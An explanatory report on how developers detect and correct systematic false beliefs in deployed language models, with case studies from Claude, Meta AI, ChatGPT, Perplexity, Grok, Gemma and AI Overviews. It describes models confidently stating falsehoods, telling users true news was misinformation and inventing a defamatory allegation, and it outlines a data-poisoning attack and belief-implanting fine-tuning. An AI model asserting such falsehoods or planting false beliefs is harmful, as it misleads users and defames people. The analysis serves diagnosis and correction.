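# Correcting a systematic false belief in an AI model already in wide use

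## What is a systematic false belief, and what would it mean to recall one?

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models on very large collections of writing and release them to the public and to other businesses. People ask them factual questions, such as what a law requires, when a company began, or how much of a medicine is safe, and some of the answers are wrong. A systematic false belief is a specific falsehood that a model asserts across many phrasings and samples and uses in its reasoning. Such a belief causes a developer particular trouble because it reaches nearly everyone who asks and affects the model's other work.

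Recall here means the whole effort to correct or withdraw a released model's false belief and to deal with its effects, including what people did because of it. Product-safety law uses the word in narrower senses.

In an invented example, a medicine has a maximum daily dose of 20 milligrams, but a widely used model gives it as 40. A patient who asks about the limit gets the answer 40, as does a nurse who asks in Spanish. When a programmer asks for a dosing calculator without mentioning a limit, the model writes code that accepts any entry up to 40. None of these answers includes any sign of doubt.

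### Where an answer comes from

The most obvious place to look for the false belief is the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model and store what it has learned. Training adjusts these numbers, billions of them or more, so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. This produces a tendency to give certain answers, rather than a table of medicines with a row that an engineer could look up and correct. Given a question about the dose, the weights assign a probability to each possible continuation, and the software draws one, with a setting called temperature controlling how much chance enters into the draw. If the weights put 97% of the probability on "40", almost every user will read 40, but if they spread it over 20, 30, 40 and 60, users will read different doses.

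A model's answers usually depend on its system prompt as well as its weights. The system prompt is text that the developer or deployer (a business that builds the model into its own product) places before every conversation, and users usually don't see it. According to Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts*, the company's Claude apps start every conversation with a system prompt, partly to provide up-to-date information. Updates to that prompt do not apply to the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model.

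Many products also use retrieval, which means they fetch documents when a user asks a question and give them to the model to answer from. Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged, unlike further training, as the medical review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* notes. A fact stored in the weights can therefore conflict with one in the documents. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave the model Llama 4 Scout a record that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013 and told it to preserve every value exactly. The model wrote 1620, the true date. This is a single case from an error analysis, and the stored date was correct, but a model could presumably also replace a correct value from a document with a false one stored in its weights.

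Last comes the output filter, software outside the model that blocks or replaces certain answers before the user sees them.

A wrong dose on the screen may therefore come from outside the model's weights. If a pharmacy's chatbot retrieved a misprinted leaflet, the pharmacy should replace the leaflet, and the model needs no correction.

### Random, outdated and systematic errors

People often call any fluent false output a "hallucination", which lumps together errors that need different treatment. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. Under identical instructions, it sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D. They reserve the word "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary in this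 way, and separate these from consistent errors that a model learned from mistakes in its training data. Their detection method looks for disagreement in meaning among repeated answers, so it does not help with consistent errors. The vocabulary is not settled, and *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" in almost the opposite sense, for fabrication that persists whatever the random seed or temperature.

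When a model's errors are random, the developer has no particular claim to recall. If the model answers the same question with 20, 30, 40 and 60 at different times, the problem is that it guesses instead of expressing uncertainty, and that needs a general fix.

An outdated belief was true when the training data ended. In a variant of the invented case, the limit really was 40 milligrams until regulators halved it in June 2026. A model whose training data stop in April will still answer 40, which its data support. Every model has such a cutoff. *GPT-6 Astra*, a page by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists April 2026 as that model's knowledge cutoff, and OpenAI released the model in September. Repeated questioning will not distinguish an outdated belief from a claim that was always false, since both produce stable answers. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi,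 2026) groups outdated information with myths and flawed sources as causes of persistent error. The distinction still matters in practice because a developer knows the cutoff date and can prepare for facts that change after it, but has no comparable warning of a falsehood that entered during training.

The same paper gives a real medical example of the systematic kind. Two versions of the small model Llama 3 8B repeatedly answered a multiple-choice question about a feverish woman, 28 weeks pregnant, with suspected Lyme disease, with the options shuffled. One version's answer changed with the order, while the other chose tetracycline every time, even though the drug has known risks in pregnancy. The two errors look identical on an ordinary benchmark because it includes each question only once.

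They measure this with a question's self-consistency, which is the probability that the model gives the same answer to two randomly chosen presentations of the question. They treat an answer as independent of the prompt when that probability is at least 0.8. If the invented model answers 40 under nine presentations out of ten and 20 under the tenth, its self-consistency is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, just above the threshold. At eight out of ten it falls to 0.68. Models can have similar accuracy on two benchmarks but differ in how consistent their errors are. They got 25 to 30% right on both TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and the medical set Med-HALT. The errors on TruthfulQA were mostly stable, but on Med-HALT the answers to more than half the questions changed with the format. Because a wrong answer may change with the format, a single transcript containing a wrong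 dose is weak evidence of a systematic belief.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled models' answers repeatedly without changing the wording of the questions. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 random samples all meant the same as the model's single most likely answer. Across models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, inconsistent errors became much rarer as size grew, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. These models are well behind today's, so the finding may not carry over, but it is some evidence against assuming that stable errors vanish as models improve. The self-consistent errors also tended to be specific to one model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5 14B consistently got wrong. A recall will therefore usually concern one developer's model rather than the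 whole industry's.

Neither study covers the full definition. Ganesh and colleagues varied the presentation and Tan and colleagues varied the sampling, but neither looked at whether the model uses the false claim in other work, as with the dosing calculator.

### Confident error in current models

One might hope that newer models simply decline to answer when they do not know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of exactly this. It puts difficult factual questions from fields such as health, law and software to a model that has no search tools, and instructs the model to answer only if it is confident. The hallucination rate is then

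incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + unanswered).

Correct answers do not enter into it. The rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have held back.

In November 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's models had much lower rates. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, reports 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, compared with 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

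These percentages are shares of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all its answers. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right, and its 11% rate applies to the other 42%, so it gave fewer than 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. The rates have both fallen and risen between releases. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra then had a higher rate than its predecessor, and Carbon had a higher rate than Argon.

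So some of the strongest models on sale still make confident errors, and the gap between 4% and 59% suggests that much of the problem depends on how a company trains its model. It is unclear how many of these errors are systematic, because the test scores only one answer per question and so can't distinguish a wrong answer the model would repeat from one it would change on a second try.

### In what sense a model "believes" something

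Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words such as "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids this problem by using the term "quasi-beliefs" for states that one can attribute to a system because of how it behaves, without taking a position on whether it has a mind. A recall requires only quasi-beliefs. Saying that the invented model believes the limit is 40 milligrams means that it consistently gives 40 as the limit and uses 40 when a task depends on it.

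Even this modest use of "belief" would fail if a model's answers to differently framed questions were unrelated, because the term would then predict nothing and there would be no single thing to correct. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether such answers are related. They took 500 cases in each of three settings, one of which was deciding which patients to screen for kidney disease, and gave a model 16 prompts about each case. Some prompts asked for a probability, some asked for a decision, and some offered a bet. From some of the answers they inferred a number between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

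Those were uncertain yes-or-no matters, not stored facts like a dose, so applying the result to the invented case requires a further inference. An experiment in *Believe It or Not* is closer to that case. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents claiming that cakes bake at 450 °F, rather than the usual 350, and then gave it tasks such as writing code for a smart oven to see which temperature it used. Models trained this way on a range of false claims used them in most such tasks. However, belief came in degrees. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law applied the law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. *Believe It or Not* uses the term *belief depth* for the extent to which a changed fact carries over to related tasks, survives challenge and is represented internally like ordinary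 knowledge, and introduces tests for it.

A recall has to address a false belief that recurs across conversations. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's degree of belief can shift as it reasons within one conversation. A user might persuade the invented model to change its answer from 40 milligrams to 20, but the next user would still read 40.

### Where the model is in use

By the time anyone notices the false dose, the model is running in many places, and the developer has more control over some than others. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, for example, announced the two models for ChatGPT Work, the coding tool Codex and the API at the same time. A developer can change the system prompt, retrieval and filters in its own apps at will.

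API customers write their own system prompts, and many keep using a snapshot, a fixed, dated version of a model that can stay available for some time after newer versions appear. For example, Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra as deprecated and recommends the newer release, but still tests the old one every 18 hours, so it must still be available.

Some models reach users under another company's name. GitHub Copilot Fusion, a programming assistant, divides its work between Anthropic and OpenAI models, according to Artificial Analysis. A user who gets a wrong answer from such a product may not know which model produced it.

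Open-weight models are the hardest to reach, since anyone may download the weights and run them. In November 2025 the programmer Simon Willison noted that a developer had Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, running on two desktop computers. Its maker, Moonshot AI, cannot switch it off on those machines. People also fine-tune downloaded models, and the resulting copies may inherit the false belief. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a released model for the cake experiment, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

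### The remedies

Remedies can act on the text around the model, the model's weights, access to the model, or the people who used it. The table defines each remedy, using the invented medicine where an example helps.

| Remedy | What it consists of |
|---|---|
| System-prompt patch | The developer or deployer adds a line to the system prompt, such as the correct 20-milligram limit. |
| Retrieval | Software fetches a trusted document, such as the medicine's official label, and gives it to the model to answer from. |
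| Output filter | Software outside the model blocks or replaces answers that contain the known falsehood. |
| Knowledge editing | Engineers change a small part of the weights to replace one stored fact, without ordinary training. |
| Fine-tuning | The developer trains the existing model further on a chosen set of texts. |
| Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) | The developer fine-tunes the model on many machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim, here the correct limit, as true. |
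| Rollback | The developer replaces the current version of the model with an earlier one. |
| Withdrawal | The developer ends access to the model on some or all of the services that offer it. |
| Notification | The developer tells users and business customers what the model got wrong and what they should do about it. |

To judge any of the technical remedies, a developer needs the residual error rate, which is the share of relevant questions that still get the false answer afterwards. This rate depends on which questions count as relevant. If the invented developer patches its app's system prompt and asks for the maximum dose a thousand times, it may well get the answer 20 each time. That result does not cover the dosing calculator or a hospital that calls last spring's snapshot through the API with its own system prompt.

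## What have companies done when released models stated falsehoods?

Companies seldom announce that they have corrected a falsehood in a released model, so the public record is short and probably unrepresentative. Most of the known cases became public between 2024 and 2026, and they involve two main kinds of error. Some models denied a real event because it happened after, or shortly before, the end of their training data. Others made claims that had never been true. The companies mostly changed the text around the model or restricted access to it, and none appears to have published a residual error rate.

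### Claude on who is president

Without help from a system prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 would deny that Donald Trump was US president. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, attributes this to the model's knowledge cutoff combined with its knowledge that Trump had falsely claimed to win the 2020 election. Presumably a mention of President Trump in 2026 resembled that claim, which appeared many times in the training data along with its refutation.

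Anthropic dealt with the problem in the system prompt of its own apps. The prompt states that Trump defeated Kamala Harris in November 2024, took office on January 20, 2025 and is the current president. It also instructs the model not to mention this unless it is relevant.

Anthropic dropped the passage with Opus 4.7, which came out on April 16, 2026 and has reliable knowledge up to January 2026. Opus 4.6 still needs it, and a patch like this has to stay in place for as long as the model is available. Anthropic keeps Opus 4.6 available for people who prefer it, so its *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026) has the same sentence about Trump in the version dated November 9, nearly seven months after Opus 4.7 came out.

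Outdated knowledge only partly explains the case. The prompt lists Opus 4.6's reliable cutoff as the end of May 2025, four months after the inauguration, so the training data should have included reports of it. Those reports were probably few compared with the years of text about Trump's defeat in 2020. People keep writing about an event long after it happens, so the last months before any cutoff are thinly covered. A developer that prepares only for events after the cutoff will therefore miss some earlier ones that the model may also get wrong.

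Neither Willison nor Anthropic says who first noticed the denials or how long afterward Anthropic added the sentence. Outsiders can only partly confirm that the remedy is in place by checking Anthropic's prompt pages. The pages show one version of the prompt for each current model, and Anthropic explains that only some chats with web search turned off use that version. Other chats use versions that the company does not publish, and API customers get no such sentence unless they write one themselves.

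Willison describes Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products. Other companies may well have made the same correction without outsiders noticing.

### A notice about two suspended models

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic needed a similar patch for news about itself. On June 12, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company suspended access to both to comply with US export controls. It restored access on July 1. Claude models whose training data predated these events might deny them if a user asked.

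Anthropic's remedy was a notice in the system prompt of Claude Opus 5, which Willison (2026) quoted on August 9. The notice includes the dates, a link to the company's statement and an explanation that the events came after the model's training data ended. The model is to confirm the suspension if asked, and to check for newer information when it can search. This version covers the return of access on July 1, so Anthropic must have written it in the 39 days before Willison's post. Willison cites no conversation in which a Claude model had denied the suspension, so the notice may have been preventive.

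Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026) includes the notice about the suspension in the versions of October 7, October 23 and November 9, along with the passage about Trump. The Opus 4.6 prompt of November 9 lacks the notice, although that model's reliable knowledge also ends more than a year before the suspension. Both prompts have a general rule against confirming or denying events after the model's knowledge ends without a search. That rule should prevent a flat denial, but with search turned off, Opus 4.6 could not tell a user what happened. Anthropic gives no reason for the difference.

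For children's medicines, the same two prompts instead restrict answers from memory. If Opus 4.6 cannot find a product's label through web search, it must not give a number from memory and should refer the person to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or a doctor. Haiku 4.5 may state a child's dose only from a label in the conversation. Neither prompt mentions an incident behind the rule. The rule would not help the adult patient in the invented example, because Haiku 4.5 is supposed to give adults who ask about their own medicine the standard dose as usual. If it had learned the false limit of 40 milligrams, it could still give the patient that figure.

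### Denials of breaking news

In July 2024 Meta AI, the assistant in Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, told some users that nobody had tried to assassinate Trump, although there had been an attempt on July 13 (The National, 2024). Joel Kaplan, Meta's vice president of global policy, gave the company's account on July 30.

Meta at first programmed its assistant not to answer questions about the shooting and to reply that it could not provide any information, according to *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses* (Kaplan, 2024). Kaplan said Meta did this because the model's training predated the event and early public discussion was full of confusion and conspiracy theories, including claims that the attempt never happened. Users complained that the assistant refused to discuss a major news event, and Kaplan acknowledged that this could look like political bias. Meta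 then updated the answers, which Kaplan conceded it should have done sooner. The assistant still gave wrong answers in what the post calls "a small number of cases", sometimes denying the event.

Seventeen days after the shooting, Meta had tried two remedies and the fault remained. It is unclear when the denials began. SiliconANGLE's *Meta faces AI accuracy issues as tech industry tackles hallucinations, deepfakes* reports that they emerged after Meta lifted the block, while Kaplan writes that the assistant "continued" to give incorrect answers. If SiliconANGLE is right, the block worked and lifting it exposed the error. Kaplan's wording suggests that some denials had occurred earlier. His post doesn't give the dates and counts that could have cleared this up, and says only that the company is working on the remaining cases.

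Similar denials appeared in January 2026, this time from products that could search the web. On January 3, hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, also denied the capture and added that sensational claims about it probably came from misinformation. Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake. ChatGPT and Perplexity suggested that the user had fallen for a false story, when they could have said they had no information about the event.

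*Wired* called such answers expected behaviour for models with a knowledge cutoff, which for that version of ChatGPT was September 2024. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) rejects this explanation. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers blame the software that decides when to search. Because the companies advertise live search, the Tow Center considers it a product defect when a chatbot doesn't use it to answer a plain question about the news.

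Two answers are not enough to show what changed. OpenAI may have adjusted the software, or the decision to search may vary from one attempt to the next. Either way, the weights probably supported the same outdated answer on both days, and retrieval supplied a better one on the second. Perplexity partly explained its error when a spokesperson told *Wired* that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". The Tow Center takes this to mean that the question received less computing power and possibly an answer from old data. Neither company appears to have announced a correction.

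### Grok and the ballot deadlines

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's social media platform X, made a false claim that a knowledge cutoff does not explain. President Joe Biden withdrew from the 2024 election on July 21. Within hours, people were sharing an answer from Grok that the ballot deadline had already passed in nine states, including Michigan, Ohio and Pennsylvania. That would have prevented the Democrats from putting a new candidate on the ballot in those states. In fact, all nine deadlines were still to come.

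The secretaries of state of five of the nine states, who are senior election officials, wrote to Musk on August 5. They dated the correction to July 31, ten days after Biden's withdrawal, but did not describe how X made it (Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State, 2024). Only paying subscribers could use Grok, but the officials wrote that copies of its answer had reached millions of people on several platforms. Changing Grok could not correct those copies. To guard against future errors, the officials also asked X to direct anyone with an election question to CanIVote.org, a site run by the secretaries' national association. OpenAI had already arranged this for ChatGPT.

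X later did something close to that. *Elon Musk's X changes Grok chatbot after states say it spread election misinformation* (Fernando, 2024) reported on August 26 that Grok now began its responses to election questions with a line recommending the official site Vote.gov. According to *X's Grok now sends users to vote.gov when they search for election* (The Decoder, 2024), the line appears when a user's query contains election-related terms. The five officials welcomed the change. But the line does not change the answer that follows, and a voter whose question lacks those terms may not see it.

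Minnesota's secretary of state, Steve Simon, called X "dismissive and detached". The company did not respond to Fernando's request for comment, so the origin of the false deadlines is unknown. The officials' letter describes Grok as a search assistant, so the claim could have come from posts that Grok retrieved. In that case, the model's weights may not have needed correction.

No published test has checked whether Grok stopped giving wrong deadlines. In a broader study, Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). That figure combines four chatbots and many kinds of question, so it can't show whether X's remedy worked, but it indicates that errors about elections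 were still common almost two years later.

### Gemma's invented allegation

Gemma is a family of open-weight models from Google. At a Senate hearing on October 29, 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee complained that Gemma had generated a false claim that the conservative activist Robby Starbuck had been accused of child rape, and that its output also said she had publicly defended him. She then learned that Gemma had generated a story about her.

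In a letter to Google's chief executive, Blackburn (2025) reported that someone had asked Gemma whether she had been accused of rape. Gemma answered that during her 1987 campaign for the state senate, a state trooper alleged a relationship with her that involved non-consensual acts. Blackburn wrote that no such trooper or accusation existed and that the campaign took place in 1998. Gemma also supplied links to supporting news articles, but they led to error pages or unrelated stories. Blackburn asked whether the claim came from the training data, from fine-tuning or from the way the model runs, and what Google would do to remove it. She also wanted Google to shut the model down until the company could control it.

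Within a day, on October 31, Google announced that it would remove Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models, "to prevent confusion". It kept the model available through the API. VentureBeat reports that Google said non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio, although users of the site must state that they are developers. Google also told the press that it had built Gemma for developers and researchers and never meant it to answer factual questions, according to Nusca (2025), in *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her*.

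Google defended itself more fully on November 6, in a letter from Karan Bhatia, its vice president of government affairs. Axios' *Google responds to Sen. Blackburn in AI "hallucination" clash* (2025) quotes his argument that such hallucinations are a technical problem common to large language models and affect people across the political spectrum. Bhatia suggested that anyone could confirm this by replacing Blackburn's name with a non-partisan one. He also blamed users who enter misleading premises, and the use of small open models as factual assistants.

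If Bhatia is right, Gemma may have had no particular false belief about Blackburn. The question already contained the idea of an accusation, and the model added invented details, as it might have done for many other names. The story about Starbuck gives this explanation some support. This explanation counters the charge of political bias, but it also makes the problem broader, because removing one false allegation would not prevent another about someone else. Neither Google nor Blackburn published repeated trials that would show whether Gemma produced the trooper story every time or a new one each time.

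In a second letter, dated November 19, Blackburn (2025) replied that removing Gemma from AI Studio had not fixed the fault. She wrote that developers had already exported the weights into hundreds of applications and could keep distributing variants of the model. She also wrote that more than 200 million people had downloaded it, though this may be a count of downloads. Blackburn is right that the fault remained, because the removal only kept casual users of AI Studio away from Gemma. It did not change the copies that other people held or the model that Google still served through the API.

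Her second argument is weaker. Blackburn observed that Gemini, Google's flagship model, does not invent an allegation when asked the same question, and she took this as proof that Google knew how to prevent the fault. It is good evidence that Google can offer a product that avoids this answer. But Gemini is a different model and runs on Google's own servers, where Google can add searches and filters. It could not add these to copies of Gemma that people had already downloaded.

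### Two searches about liver tests

Google made an even narrower correction in January 2026. Its search engine shows AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above some results. *The Guardian* found that summaries about liver blood tests gave normal ranges without allowing for a patient's age, sex or ethnicity. These factors affect whether a result is normal, so someone with a worrying result could have thought it was healthy.

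After *The Guardian* presented its findings, Google removed the summaries for two searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about "liver function tests". The newspaper reported the removal on Sunday, January 11, and Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* confirmed that neither search produced a summary by Tuesday morning. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) notes that the removal covered only specific phrases. According to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*, slightly reworded searches could still bring up a summary, though it might not repeat the original mistake.

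Google declined to comment on individual removals and said only that it acts when summaries lack context or fall short of its policies. Anyone who had relied on one of the old summaries would have had to learn of the problem from the press.

### The cases compared

The errors behind both Claude patches, Meta AI's denials and the denials of Maduro's capture came from outdated or limited knowledge of recent events. Gemma's allegation was made up. Grok's deadlines had never been true either, though it is unclear whether Grok made them up or repeated someone else's claim. The liver ranges were incomplete.

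In every case where the finder is known, a user, journalist or public official outside the company found the falsehood. Outsiders also ran the only follow-up checks with public results. The times in the table start from different points because the date of the first false answer is often unknown.

| Case | Kind of error | Who found it | Time to remedy | Remedy | Who was told | Published evidence of success |
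|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude denies that Trump is president | Outdated or thin knowledge | Unknown | Unknown | Sentence in the system prompt, dropped with Opus 4.7 | No direct notice known; the prompt is public | None known |
| Claude might deny the 2026 suspension of two models | Outdated knowledge | Unknown; possibly preventive | At most 39 days after access returned | Notice in several system prompts | Users who ask; the prompts are public | None known |
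| Meta AI denies the attempt on Trump's life | Outdated knowledge | Users | Unfinished 17 days after the event | Block on answers, then updated answers | The public, through a blog post | None; Meta acknowledged remaining errors |
| ChatGPT and Perplexity deny Maduro's capture | Outdated knowledge, with a failure to search | *Wired* | ChatGPT correct two days later | None announced | Perplexity explained its error to *Wired* | One correct ChatGPT answer, from the Tow Center |
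| Grok gives wrong ballot deadlines | Never true; origin unknown | State election officials raised it | 10 days for the claim; link reported 21 days after the letter | Unexplained correction, then a link to Vote.gov | Users who ask about elections see the link | None known; officials confirmed both changes |
| Gemma invents an allegation against Blackburn | Invented claim | Blackburn raised it | 1 day after the senator's letter | Removal from AI Studio; API kept | The public, through a post on X; Blackburn, by letter | None; downloaded copies unchanged |
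| AI Overviews give misleading liver test ranges | Missing context | *The Guardian* | Unknown; done by January 11, 2026 | Summaries removed for two searches | No notice to users known | Press checks: both searches clear, reworded ones not always |

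## How can a developer tell that a model holds a false belief, and where it came from?

Outsiders still can't tell whether Gemma held a stable false belief about Senator Blackburn. A developer can settle such a question by rerunning the model under controlled conditions. The same tests show which part of the product produces the false claim, and therefore which remedies could work.

### Reproducing the answer

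The developer should first confirm from an authoritative source that the answer is false, then ask the model the question many times in new conversations. Next, the developer should vary the wording and the language, and set tasks that depend on the fact without mentioning it. In the invented case, that means asking for the maximum dose in English and Spanish, and requesting the dosing calculator.

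None of these prompts should contain the falsehood. If a user writes "since the limit is 40 milligrams, how should I space my tablets?", a model may accept the figure even though it would answer 20 if asked for the limit directly. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that models often leave users' false statements unchallenged, even when they can identify those statements as false in a fact-checking task. The models also objected less to a statement attributed to a textbook than to one attributed to a friend. A developer therefore needs the whole conversation behind a complaint, because the model's last answer may not show the cause.

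Testing in several languages helps rule out an error tied to one phrasing but does not locate the source. When Slocum and colleagues trained models on English documents containing a false claim, the models were just as likely to give the false answer in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English. The same was true of models that had the claim only in their system prompt.

A good test also includes questions on which the true and the false belief agree. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, call these "neighbours". If one belief puts a medicine's daily limit at 20 milligrams and the other puts it at 40, they disagree about whether 30 is too much but agree that 15 is within the limit and 50 exceeds it. A model that also gets 15 and 50 wrong has some broader confusion about the medicine.

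They used such questions to study a false belief that a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, had picked up in ordinary training. Python's rounding function turns 54.5 into 54 because it rounds exact halves to the nearest even number. The model answered 55, following the school rule of rounding halves up, and made this kind of error in 61% of samples. On similar cases such as 55.5, where both rules give 56, its most likely answer was right 49 times out of 50. So the model could round numbers but had learned the wrong rule for Python.

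The consistency of a model's answer is no evidence of whether it is true. Tan and colleagues used science questions to test semantic entropy, the detection method that looks for disagreement among repeated answers. It rated a wrong answer from Llama 3.1 8B as more suspicious than a right one 88% of the time when the errors varied between samples, but only 46% of the time when the model repeated the error, which is slightly worse than chance. Adding information from a second model's internal states improved another detector's score on repeated errors from 73% to 83%. Since different models seldom share a stable error, a developer could look for false beliefs at little expense by asking another company's model the same questions and checking every disagreement against a source.

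### Finding the part that supplies the falsehood

Once the model repeats the answer, the developer can remove one part of the product at a time and ask the question again. Two of the comparisons in the table involve the model's history. Developers first train a model on a large body of text (pretraining) and then turn it into an assistant with further training on examples and feedback (post-training). They usually keep a copy from before post-training, called the base model.

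| Test | If the false answer disappears | If it remains |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the system prompt | The prompt supplied it, and the developer should correct the prompt. | The source lies elsewhere, though a new line in the prompt may still work as a patch. |
| Switch off retrieval | A document supplied it, and the developer should replace the document or change the search. | With the system prompt also removed, the weights probably hold it. A trusted document may override it. |
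| Ask an earlier snapshot | The belief entered between the two versions. Rollback could remove it, and the developer can search the newer training data for the cause. | Rollback to that snapshot will not help. |
| Ask the base model | Post-training introduced the belief or turned a weak guess into a firm answer. The developer should correct that stage and train again. | The belief probably dates from pretraining. The developer can edit or retrain the current model and should correct the text before training the next one. |

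Removing part of the product can also make a false answer appear. Claude Opus 4.6 denied that Trump was president only when its system prompt lacked the relevant sentence, and ChatGPT denied Maduro's capture when it did not search the web. In such cases, the model's weights hold the outdated belief and another part of the product hides it. The developer's own app may then answer correctly while API customers still get the false answer.

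The comparison with the base model takes some care, because a base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Chauhan and colleagues handled this by putting a few worked examples before each question. Outsiders can rarely run this test on a commercial model or compare snapshots the developer has retired.

### Errors repeated in training text

Researchers have compared model versions to find out when at least one real error, the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", first appeared. The phrase sounds like a laboratory technique but is nonsense. Gizmodo's *A scanning error created a fake science term* reports that it may have come from a 1959 paper on bacterial cell walls, when software read straight across two columns and joined unrelated words. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* counted nearly two dozen articles that used the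 phrase or a close variant.

Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" into AI models and called it a "digital fossil". Witzenberger told Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real — it’s not* that GPT-3 produces the phrase but older models do not, which indicates roughly when the error entered the models. It probably entered through Common Crawl, a free collection of text from billions of web pages. Many companies train on Common Crawl, which could explain why Anthropic's Claude 3.5 also produced the phrase. An error in a shared source can therefore affect models from several developers.

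A developer that finds such a source can clean the text before training its next model. The obvious method is a keyword filter, but it would also delete legitimate references, including the researchers' own article, according to a passage from that article in Information for Practice. Cleaning the text also doesn't change a model that has already learned from it.

### Deliberately planted misinformation

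Someone could also put a falsehood into the training text on purpose. Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated such an attack in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). They replaced 0.001% of a model's training text, one million of 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with misinformation about vaccines. This took 2,000 generated articles that cost US$5, and harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%, according to their summary in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. An attacker would only need to host the articles where a developer might collect them, and would not need access to the model.

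The 4.8% covers harmful content in general, so it does not show how often the model would repeat a particular planted claim. But a specific medicine may be an easier target than vaccines. According to the study's supplement, names of specific medications are among the rarest of the medical terms counted in The Pile, a public training collection, so there would presumably be little other text to contradict a planted false dose.

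A developer could not tell a planted falsehood from an innocent error by looking only at the model's answers. It would have to find the training documents that taught the model the claim. If someone had planted them, the developer should also look for other claims from the same source, since correcting the reported one would leave the rest in place.

### Training that rewards guessing

A model can also state falsehoods that appear nowhere in its training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show why with a mathematical argument that assumes error-free training data. They compare generating a statement with the simpler job of judging whether a given statement is valid. A model can serve as a judge if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. The two error rates are then related by

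rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged statements − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − δ.

The misjudgement rate comes from a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. The term δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the training text, and the researchers argue that it is small after pretraining. A person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the subtracted fraction is small too. A model that can't tell the right date from the others misjudges close to half the statements, and nearly every date it generates will be wrong. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

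Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Developers who train models to do well on such tests encourage guessing.

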